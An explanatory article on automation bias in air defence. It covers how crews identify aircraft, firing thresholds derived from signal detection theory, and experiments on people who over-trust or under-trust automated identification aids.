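# Automation bias and the misidentification of targets in air defence

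## How air defence crews identify aircraft, and what automation bias is

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and stopping them before they do damage. Crews do this from warships, land-based missile batteries and fighter aircraft. Almost all of them use a computer that turns radar echoes into symbols on a screen and, in many systems, also suggests which symbols are enemies. Misidentification covers two errors. In a false alarm, the crew treats a harmless object as hostile and can kill civilians or people on its own side. In a miss, the crew treats a hostile object as harmless and may lose the ship or city it is protecting.

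One common explanation for such errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking other information. It explains some shootdowns better than others. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare two American cases. They argue that Patriot missile operators in Iraq in 2003 trusted incorrect output from their system, and three allied aircrew died. Aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the crew misread correct output and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Distinguishing between these kinds of cases requires knowing what information a crew has before it fires and how long it has to examine it.

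### From radar echo to missile launch

The US military publishes its procedure in some detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set it out in the 21 April 2017 edition of *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (dated in C4ISRNET's *Joint staff links cyber ops to countering air missile threats*, 2017), which a new edition replaced in April 2023. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes one changed verb in the definition of combat identification. Its *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, still relies on the same authorities and firing orders.

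Suppose a radar picks up an object 100 km away, flying straight at a missile battery at 800 km/h. That is a normal speed for an airliner and well below a fighter's top speed. The object covers about 13 km a minute and will be overhead in seven and a half minutes. These figures are illustrative, but every crew has to make a similar calculation.

The machine does most of the first job. A single radar return is only a detection, and the computer or an operator must evaluate it before it becomes a track, which is the record the system keeps of one object, with its number, position, course and, in time, an identity. The system can also remove tracks. Kahn and colleagues describe a setting in Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and on many later US warships, that removes anything from the display that matches preset criteria for clutter such as weather. At this point the crew is watching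 and has about seven minutes left.

The next step is IFF, identification friend or foe. An interrogator on the ground or aboard ship sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft replies. Aegis can automatically interrogate everything inside a chosen area, so this step takes almost no time. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the codes to send one.

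The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is an enemy. A reply arrives only if the interrogator works, the aircraft carries a working transponder, someone has turned it on and loaded that day's codes, and the signals get through in both directions. If any of these conditions fails, the crew gets no reply from a friendly aircraft, just as it would from an enemy without the codes. A foreign airliner has no military codes, though it will normally answer a civil interrogation. If an air force flies 200 sorties a day and one in a hundred has such a fault, an average of two friendly flights a day will fail to reply, even on days when no enemy comes.

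Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 US Navy training manual that warns sailors that the IFF equipment itself may well be faulty, and advises them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Only the lack of time explains the difference between the two pieces of advice. The crew has fewer ways to identify the contact with two minutes left than with seven, but a missing reply is no stronger evidence that it is an enemy.

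The crew now turns to other ways of identifying the aircraft. A data link, such as the Link 16 radio network, lets units share tracks and their own positions, so a friendly fighter can appear on the ship's screen by reporting its own position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count this as positive identification, along with IFF, an authenticated voice report that matches the radar contact, sensors that recognise an aircraft without its cooperation, and visual identification. They also warn that units on the same network may not see the same identity information, since each system implements the link's messages differently and has its own displays. One crew may see "friendly" on its screen while another sees "unknown" for the same aircraft. To address this, planners limit the number of identity symbols in use.

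When crews lack positive evidence of an aircraft's identity, they have to judge it by its behaviour. Procedural identification treats an aircraft as friendly as long as it follows the airspace rules on corridor, height, heading and time. An aircraft that breaks these rules and has not been positively identified may count as hostile. The machine supplies the course and altitude, but a person often has to judge whether a turn or a descent means anything. Civil corridors stay open to airliners, including an adversary's, until the proper authority closes them. Crews may also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which the doctrine calls "guilt by association". This can lead them to classify a friendly aircraft as hostile or a hostile one as friendly. If the battery has spent its time on radio calls and comparisons, the contact may now be 60 km and four and a half minutes away.

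An operator or a computer must then identify each track, using a logic tree set out in the doctrine to sort it into categories such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. In manual mode, the operator of a Patriot battery weighs the track's location, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions. In automatic identification mode, the computer weighs the same four things, according to Kahn and colleagues. Automation therefore makes this step faster but adds no new evidence, and an operator who wants to check the result independently has to use other sources, such as the data link, the radio or another unit's radar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept automatic identification as a way to relieve operators in crowded skies, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

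What the label permits depends on the weapons control order in force:

- **Hold:** units fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- **Tight:** units fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Free:** units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

A crew may fire on a silent contact marked "unknown" under weapons free but not under weapons tight, even though the aircraft is the same. The order determines whether the crew needs evidence that a contact is hostile before firing, or evidence that it is friendly before holding fire. Commanders choose the order according to the threat they expect and which error they fear more. US forces generally pass it by voice and text chat, so it reaches the crew by a different route from the track. When the contact is 40 km away, the crew has three minutes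 left.

The last step is getting permission to fire. Commit authority allows a unit to prepare, for instance by tracking the target with its fire-control radar, but the unit needs engagement authority to shoot. Under centralised control, the battery must ask a higher headquarters about each track, while under decentralised control the headquarters watches and steps in only in exceptional cases. A battery that has lost all communications decides alone, within the rules and orders it already has.

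In the doctrine's example of how to divide engagement authority, sector commanders or their superiors normally keep the decision for enemy aircraft, while missile batteries receive it for ballistic missiles, which leave no time to ask. Under that arrangement, if a computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the decision also passes to a more junior crew with less chance to consult.

When an aircraft is 20 km away, the crew has ninety seconds, and its own missile needs part of that time to reach the target. The crew may still be able to stop the missile after launch. An order to cease engagement stops further firing but lets missiles already in the air continue. The emergency order, "hold fire", also requires the crew to stop those missiles if the equipment can do it.

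### Approving a shot and vetoing one

Human supervision can mean that a person approves an automated engagement, monitors it, or is able to stop it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out and ranks the threats, but a person has to act before anything launches. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its set parameters, and the person can only halt the engagement. Aegis has equivalent modes. Both systems have a separate setting for identification, so a crew can approve every shot by hand and still rely on a computer to identify the target.

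If a distracted or doubtful operator does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode. Holding fire is harmless if the target is friendly but may be fatal if it is not. To stop a mistaken launch in automatic mode, the operator has to notice the error, become sure enough of it to intervene, and do so in time. The argument for automatic mode is that even a competent operator would be too slow against some targets, especially ballistic missiles.

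The power to approve can also become a formality. Kahn and colleagues cite one researcher's view that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) attributes part of the problem to the equipment. Operators use screens and controls to monitor, override or shut down a weapon, but they can do so effectively only if the equipment is usable and they have trained on it.

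### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias affects pilots as well as missile crews. In a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist responded to an engine fire by advising pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of the pilots complied, although their cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automation can account for only about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

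Shutting down that engine was a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated recommendation. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the automated system gave no warning. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who misses a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan. In air defence, a crew makes a commission error when it shoots down a friendly aircraft because the system wrongly labelled it "hostile", and an omission error when it ignores an attacker because the system never flagged it.

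In both aviation examples, evidence that the machine was wrong was available, and Jovchevski and colleagues require this for an error to count as automation bias. By their definition, a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. For similar reasons, they do not apply the term to Israeli analysts who reportedly approved targets from the Lavender system in Gaza after checking them for a few seconds. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the fault lay in how the military used the system. Kahn and colleagues use a less strict definition, and treat time pressure, workload and stress as conditions that can make automation bias worse or better.

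The disagreement over the definition matters in practice when a crew has ninety seconds left. The stricter definition is better for examining a shootdown because it requires the investigator to identify the information the operator neglected and show that there was time to use it. Without that step, "automation bias" can become a polite way of blaming the operator.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator knows of that evidence but defers to the machine anyway. Researchers explain the two forms differently. In one account, people use the automated cue as a shortcut to save effort. In the other, they overestimate the machine's competence.

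There is no firm line between the weak form of automation bias and complacency, in which an operator assumes a system is working and monitors it too loosely. Complacency concerns a person's attention and can last for years without consequence, whereas automation bias shows in a particular decision. Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form and complacency have much in common, and some of the research they draw on attributes both to excessive trust.

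Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. A person rejects an automated recommendation that is correct, or more reliable than their own judgement. Experiments have found it in people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes, even where the algorithm still outperforms them. Ordinary misperception, such as misreading a number or looking at the wrong track, involves no attitude to the machine. Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, but they also say the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing. Misperception fits that description better, because a crew can hardly have rejected information it had not taken in.

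When a ship shoots down a friendly fighter on its way home, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the operator accepted a false label without checking the data link, the navy can require a second source before firing, or redesign the display to show the evidence beside the label. Those changes will not help an operator who saw the conflict and deferred to the machine. That operator needs practice with a machine that is sometimes wrong, and the authority to contradict it. If the system correctly marked the fighter as friendly and the crew overrode it, teaching crews to distrust computers would make the next accident more likely. If the crew misread the altitude, they need a clearer display or a lighter workload. If the fighter's transponder had failed, the data link was down and nobody could reach the pilot by radio, greater vigilance at the console could not have saved the aircraft, and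 the money should go into the equipment.

Jovchevski and colleagues favour design tools that put deliberate friction between a recommendation and the decision, so that the operator has to think before agreeing. Such tools address both the weak and the strong forms of automation bias, but they also take time, which a crew under attack may not have.

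## How expected threat and the cost of error set the threshold for firing

A crew with no time left to check must still decide whether to fire, often on evidence that could fit either a friendly aircraft or an enemy. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, gives a rule for how strong the evidence of hostility should be before the crew fires. The rule requires estimates of how common enemies are and how bad each kind of error would be.

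The two correct outcomes are called a hit, when the crew fires at an enemy, and a correct rejection, when it lets a harmless aircraft pass. With the same evidence, a crew can reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses, and vice versa.

### The formula

The rule measures evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the aircraft were hostile than if it were harmless. If one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to reply and an enemy never replies, the silent transponder from the previous section has a likelihood ratio of 100.

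The crew should fire when:

likelihood ratio > [P(friendly) / P(hostile)] × [(value of rightly holding + cost of shooting a friend) / (value of a right kill + cost of a miss)]

Everything to the right of the sign is the firing threshold. Its terms are:

- **P(friendly) / P(hostile):** the odds that a track is harmless before the crew has looked at it. "Friendly" here includes civilian aircraft. With nine harmless aircraft for every enemy, the term is 9.
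- **Value of rightly holding:** whatever the crew's side gains when a harmless aircraft flies on. Most examples set it at zero.
- **Cost of shooting a friend:** the deaths, and any military or political damage that follows.
- **Value of a right kill:** any gain beyond the damage prevented. A bonus or medal for a kill would count here and lower the threshold.
- **Cost of a miss:** the damage the enemy does after getting through.

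The formula comes from comparing the value of firing with the value of holding fire. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, given everything the crew has seen. Firing is worth p × (value of a right kill) − (1 − p) × (cost of shooting a friend). Holding is worth (1 − p) × (value of rightly holding) − p × (cost of a miss). Firing is worth more than holding when the odds of hostility, p / (1 − p), exceed the second bracket of the formula. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so dividing by the odds before the evidence gives the threshold for the likelihood ratio.

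### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that shooting a friend has a cost of 100, failing to fire at an enemy has a cost of 50, and the other two values are zero. The second bracket is then 100/50 = 2, so the crew should fire once the odds that a track is hostile are better than two to one, a probability of more than two-thirds. The crew needs the same certainty however many enemies there are, but it needs much stronger evidence to reach it when enemies are rare. The evidence threshold is 9 × 2 = 18 if 10% of tracks are hostile and 1 × 2 = 2 if 50% are.

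Calculating the error rates also requires a measure of how well the evidence separates friendly aircraft from hostile ones. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model, in which the evidence from each group follows a bell curve and the two curves have the same width. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. If d' is 2, the midpoint between the peaks lies one standard deviation above the average friendly aircraft and one below the average hostile one. The firing threshold lies ln(LR)/d' standard deviations above that midpoint, where LR is the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

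For a threshold of 18, the logarithm is 2.89 and half of it is 1.45. The crew therefore fires only when the evidence is at least 2.45 standard deviations above the friendly average, as it is for about 0.7% of friendly aircraft. This firing point is 0.45 above the hostile average, and about 33% of hostile aircraft exceed it. For a threshold of 2, the logarithm is 0.69 and half of it is 0.35. The firing point is then 1.35 above the friendly average and 0.65 below the hostile average, so the crew fires on about 9% of friendly aircraft and 74% of hostile ones. A third case, in which enemies are very rare, is in the table.

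| Expected share of hostile tracks | Threshold | Friendly aircraft fired on | Hostile aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | about 0.01% | 5% |
| 10% | 18 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 9% | 74% |

Suppose that 1,000 tracks include 100 enemies. A crew that knows this shoots six or seven friendly aircraft and stops 33 enemies. A second crew, convinced by an intelligence warning that half the tracks are hostile, shoots about 80 friendly aircraft and stops 74 enemies. The second crew applied the formula correctly but used a wrong estimate of the threat, so reading the screen more carefully would not have helped.

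Only better evidence can reduce both errors together. With d' at 4 instead of 2, and 10% of tracks hostile, the crew would fire on about 0.3% of friendly aircraft and 90% of hostile ones. An order to be more careful or more aggressive reduces one error by increasing the other. Weapons control orders have this effect because "weapons free" sets a low threshold for firing and "weapons tight" a high one, though neither states it as a number.

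### Why most "hostile" labels can be wrong

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of hostile tracks "hostile" and wrongly gives the same label to 5% of harmless ones. If one track in 100 is hostile, a "hostile" label is right only about 16% of the time, though an operator could easily conclude that it is 95% reliable.

Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier labels 95 of them correctly. It also mislabels 5% of the 9,900 harmless tracks, or 495, as hostile. Of its 590 "hostile" labels, 95 are right, or about 16%. The same classifier's "hostile" labels would be right about 68% of the time if 10% of tracks were hostile, and 95% of the time if half were.

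The label has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. With the invented costs above, that just passes the threshold of 18 when 10% of tracks are hostile, but falls far short of the 198 needed when 1% are. A silent transponder, with a ratio of 100, would also fall short at 1%, because the odds that the track was hostile would be only roughly even. The problem is worst where almost everything in the air is friendly, as it was over Iraq in 2003.

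This complicates the idea of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The classifier in the example labels 95% of all tracks correctly, yet an operator who fires on its "hostile" labels alone will usually hit a harmless aircraft. An operator who doubts most of those labels is using the machine properly, not showing algorithm aversion. But if five out of six warnings are false, operators may start to dismiss all of them, including the correct ones.

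To bring the labels up to the two-thirds standard when 1% of tracks are hostile, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the crew could require a second source, but a second screen that repeats the first one's label would add no information. If the second source were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, nearly 80% of the tracks that both labelled hostile would be hostile.

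### Whether people set their thresholds this way

People adjust their thresholds in the direction the formula requires, but usually by too little. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, tested this on 319 people recruited online. Participants saw two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and chose the one with more dots. On some trials, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely as the other to be right. On others, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. Wrong answers lost no points.

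Both cues should have moved the threshold by the same amount at a given level of discriminability. For cues favouring the left that appeared before the squares, the median threshold under the likelihood cue was 0.58 standard deviations from neutral, against an optimum of 0.76. Under the points cue it was 0.19, against an optimum of 0.69. The threshold moved less than it should have with both kinds of cue, whether participants saw them before or after the dots.

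The result for likelihood depends on which odds are used to calculate the best threshold. The experimenters told participants that the cue's odds were three to one, but the side it favoured was right on only 66% of trials, or about two to one. For the true odds, the best threshold was a little under 0.5, and participants slightly overshot it. They received no feedback after each trial, so they had little chance to discover the discrepancy. In effect they acted on what they had been told, much as a crew acts on its briefing.

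One explanation for the weak effect of points is that people want to be right as well as to earn points. Favouring the more likely answer serves both aims, but favouring an answer only because it earns more points means being wrong more often. A second explanation is that a poor threshold often adds little to total losses. In the worked example, when 10% of tracks were hostile, a crew that treated both kinds of error as equally bad would use a threshold of 9 instead of 18. Its total losses would rise by only about 7%, which the crew would hardly notice from experience. Yet in 1,000 tracks it would shoot about 16 friendly aircraft instead of six or seven, and the extra enemies it stopped would offset most of that increase in the total.

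If air defence crews behave like the people in this experiment, telling them that enemies are rare will restrain them more than telling them that shooting down a friendly aircraft is a very serious error. Extrapolating from squares of dots to missiles is a large step, though a search experiment had a similar result. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, the frequency of a target had a stronger effect than the reward for finding it when the two conflicted, although unequal rewards did help people find the rarer targets.

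Deciding on a threshold in advance may also help. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, observers either chose between two answers or explicitly set the threshold between them. They adjusted too little to changing odds in both tasks, but came closer to the best threshold when they set it themselves.

### Rare targets and frequent ones

Crews on a long, quiet watch risk missing a real threat, the opposite of the danger when crews expect an attack. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 observers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. Observers missed 7% of the tools at the 50% rate and 30% at the 1% rate, although the points system stressed finding the target. At the 1% rate, each observer saw only 20 targets in 2,000 pictures, so the individual miss rates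 are rough, but later work has confirmed the pattern many times.

Mitroff and Biggs found an even larger difference in a baggage-screening game, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in trained airport staff, so training does not remove it.

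These misses could mean that people see less well when targets are rare, or that they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. Rarity shifted the threshold by 1.80 standard deviations of the studies' scores, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on how well people told targets from non-targets. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger studies found weaker effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

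The shift was larger when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without such feedback, rarity can push the threshold the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people classified objects one at a time and, as one category became rarer, put more borderline objects into it. Air defence crews seldom learn promptly whether they were right about every track they let pass. A quiet month could therefore make a crew slow to recognise an enemy or lead it to see hostility in flights it would once have ignored. The experiments do not show which is more likely.

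When targets are common, the typical error becomes a false alarm. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* reports that searchers who often met their targets identified them quickly, but often reported targets that were not there. Training can have a similar effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the detection of rare targets, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though these also led to more false alarms. A crew fresh from an exercise with many simulated attackers might keep a similarly low threshold for firing when most of the aircraft around them are airliners, although none of these experiments tested missile crews.

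### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the expected threat changes the odds but not the evidence. In practice, expecting a threat may also change how people interpret the evidence. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers often model a cue that comes before the stimulus as giving one answer a head start, or as making evidence for it build up faster. An operator who expects an attack may both need less evidence and read an ambiguous descent as an attack run, and so count the same warning twice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people were also worse at telling the squares apart when a cue had shifted their threshold, apparently because they could not hold the new threshold steady from trial to trial.

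These studies also did not reproduce the stress of combat, since participants risked only a few points or a small bonus. Fear might change a crew's threshold, its ability to tell aircraft apart, or both, and the formula cannot predict which. The formula also treats the choice as fire or hold, whereas a crew with four minutes left can wait for another IFF reply or a radio call. Waiting may improve the evidence, but it leaves less time for an interception.

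The formula describes one decision-maker with one set of costs. The crew of a ship under threat may worry more about failing to fire on an attacker, while commanders at headquarters may worry more about shooting down an airliner. How they share the decision then changes the effective threshold. Suppose two officers each fire on 9% of friendly aircraft and 74% of hostile ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.8% and the hit rate to 55%. If either can fire alone, the rates rise to 17% and 93%.

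Officers who look at the same display and hear the same warnings will often make the same mistake, so a second approval protects friendly aircraft less than this calculation suggests. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, having two people search together was one of the six methods that failed to help with rare targets.

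## Experiments on people who check a machine's identification

Whether one officer or two must approve a shot, someone has to check the computer's identification of the target against the other evidence. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how reliably people do this kind of checking. In a typical experiment, a participant works with an automated aid that occasionally fails, and can always see accurate evidence of the failure.

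### An aid that fails 12 times in 100

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known version of the experiment in 1999, as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 events in all.

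Half the students also had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and display the correct response. It missed six events and displayed a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed (2.44 of the six on average), while students without an aid overlooked 3% of the same events. Since both groups had the same gauges, the aid must have caused most of these omission errors. When the aid displayed a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (3.92 of the six on average). Only one student followed none of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

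Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the 12 where the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, but for an air defence crew, shooting down one airliner could outweigh handling many routine tracks correctly.

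The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but the students estimated both figures at about 82%. This fits better with the idea that people use an automated cue to save effort than with the idea that they overestimate the machine. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In Aviation Today's report on the results, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka compared this to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group.

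Belief in the machine may matter more when contrary evidence is easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in one early experiment by Skitka's group, where all the data were easy to access, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. In a study published in 2000, the link was fairly weak. Skitka's group concluded that attention and effort matter more when the evidence is harder to get. A missile operator might therefore ignore a contradictory altitude on the same screen because they trust the system, but fail to radio another unit because it takes effort.

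### Whether expertise protects

Students in a laboratory have little experience of flying or automation, but professional pilots have made the same errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without other signs of one. If a survey asked missile crews whether they check the computer's label, their answers could also differ from what they do.

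Experience does not have a consistent effect on automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. In a 1998 study of airline cockpits, by contrast, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

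In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They found complacency mainly where other tasks competed for the operator's attention. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace. A lighter workload might therefore help a crew without removing the problem.

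Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. They also found more when the aid shows no confidence level for each case. By that reasoning, a screen that shows a track's height, speed and missing IFF reply should produce less bias than one that shows only the word "hostile".

### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

Most of this research comes from cockpits and hospitals. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to air defence by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same test to American officer cadets.

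Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they completed ten trials with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier trials, they could see enough to work out the right answer. In some of the harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden.

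After answering, participants saw a message with a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still undergoing testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In a ninth of the conditions, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

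Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, while those with a little more tended to rely on it too much. At high levels of experience the effect levelled off. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A plausible explanation is that beginners learn what AI can do before they learn how it fails.

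If the same pattern holds for missile crews, a short introductory course could turn operators who distrust a new system into operators who trust it too much. The survey cannot establish this, because the researchers compared people who already differed in experience and did not train anyone. The upper end of the curve is also hard to measure, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's AI questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn therefore gave these questions a fifth of the weight in their index and based the rest on participants' own reports of their familiarity and experience with AI.

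### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 international survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

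The measure of automation bias included only the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could have checked the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The published rates are easy to misread because they use two different denominators.

| | Civilians | Cadets | Trials counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
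| The same error, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice only, 870 across both groups |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |

The first row includes trials on which the advice was correct and nobody could have made the error. The advice was wrong about half the time, so removing these trials roughly doubles the rates. Dividing 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18.0%, and dividing 20 by half of 516 gives 7.8%. These are close to the adjusted figures, so almost all of the difference between the first two rows comes from the change of denominator, and very little from the statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

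Even the higher rates probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer. The researchers counted an error only when someone switched to the wrong answer they were advised to give, so people who had already chosen that answer could not make the error. In the practice rounds, civilians were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. If their first answers in the easier trials were as accurate as in practice, civilians who started with a correct answer abandoned it after wrong advice about 35% of the time, and cadets about 11%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

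The third row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call this result algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They say they counted only trials on which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 702 civilians did 3,510 easier trials, and about 45% of all trials came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 of the easier trials would have included it. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 520. The totals of 1,592 and 516 therefore seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, even those on which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

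If so, the 45% includes people who were right from the start, got the same answer from the AI and sensibly kept it. About half the trials had correct advice, so the figure would mean that people "rejected" correct advice nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe if many of them had already chosen the same answer. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower, and the similar totals do not show that cadets and civilians are equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who keeps an answer may be confident in it without particularly distrusting the algorithm.

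The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, although it is based on only 20 errors. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted rates, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. It is less clear that the errors had much to do with automation, because neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst. Much of what the experiment measured may be a general willingness to take advice.

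The civilians may also have had better reasons to take advice. Their practice score of 52% was hardly better than guessing between two answers. The picture contained the evidence that the advice was wrong, as the strict definition of automation bias requires, but the picture is little help to someone who cannot read it. For such a person, deferring to an adviser with "extensive testing and training" would be reasonable.

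Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and AI training explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, but once the model controlled for group, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The model allowed only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. It also did not adjust for differences between the groups in nationality and in the year they took the survey.

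### Remedies that researchers have tested

A better test of training is to give it to some people and not to others. Skitka did this in a second experiment with 144 students, using the same flight simulation. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

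Only the lesson about the errors made a measurable difference. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who simply had to verify and 3.84 for those who learned only that they could verify. This partly fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. The lesson reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the last group, but participants who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

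Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that an operator can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event, so the operator has to scan the gauges constantly. Training an air defence crew to question every "hostile" label would do little to help it notice an attacker the system had not flagged.

A second person did not help either. The "co-pilot" was supposed to monitor the same instruments but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, much as a real crew member has other duties. The experiment was small, with about eight crews for each combination of training, crew size and prompt, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But it does not support the assumption that two people at a console will catch twice as many of the computer's errors.

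In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students had to justify. Students made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to account for their tracking or response speed did not have the same effect. A commander who judges crews mainly on how quickly they engage a target may therefore not get them to check the machine's identifications more carefully.

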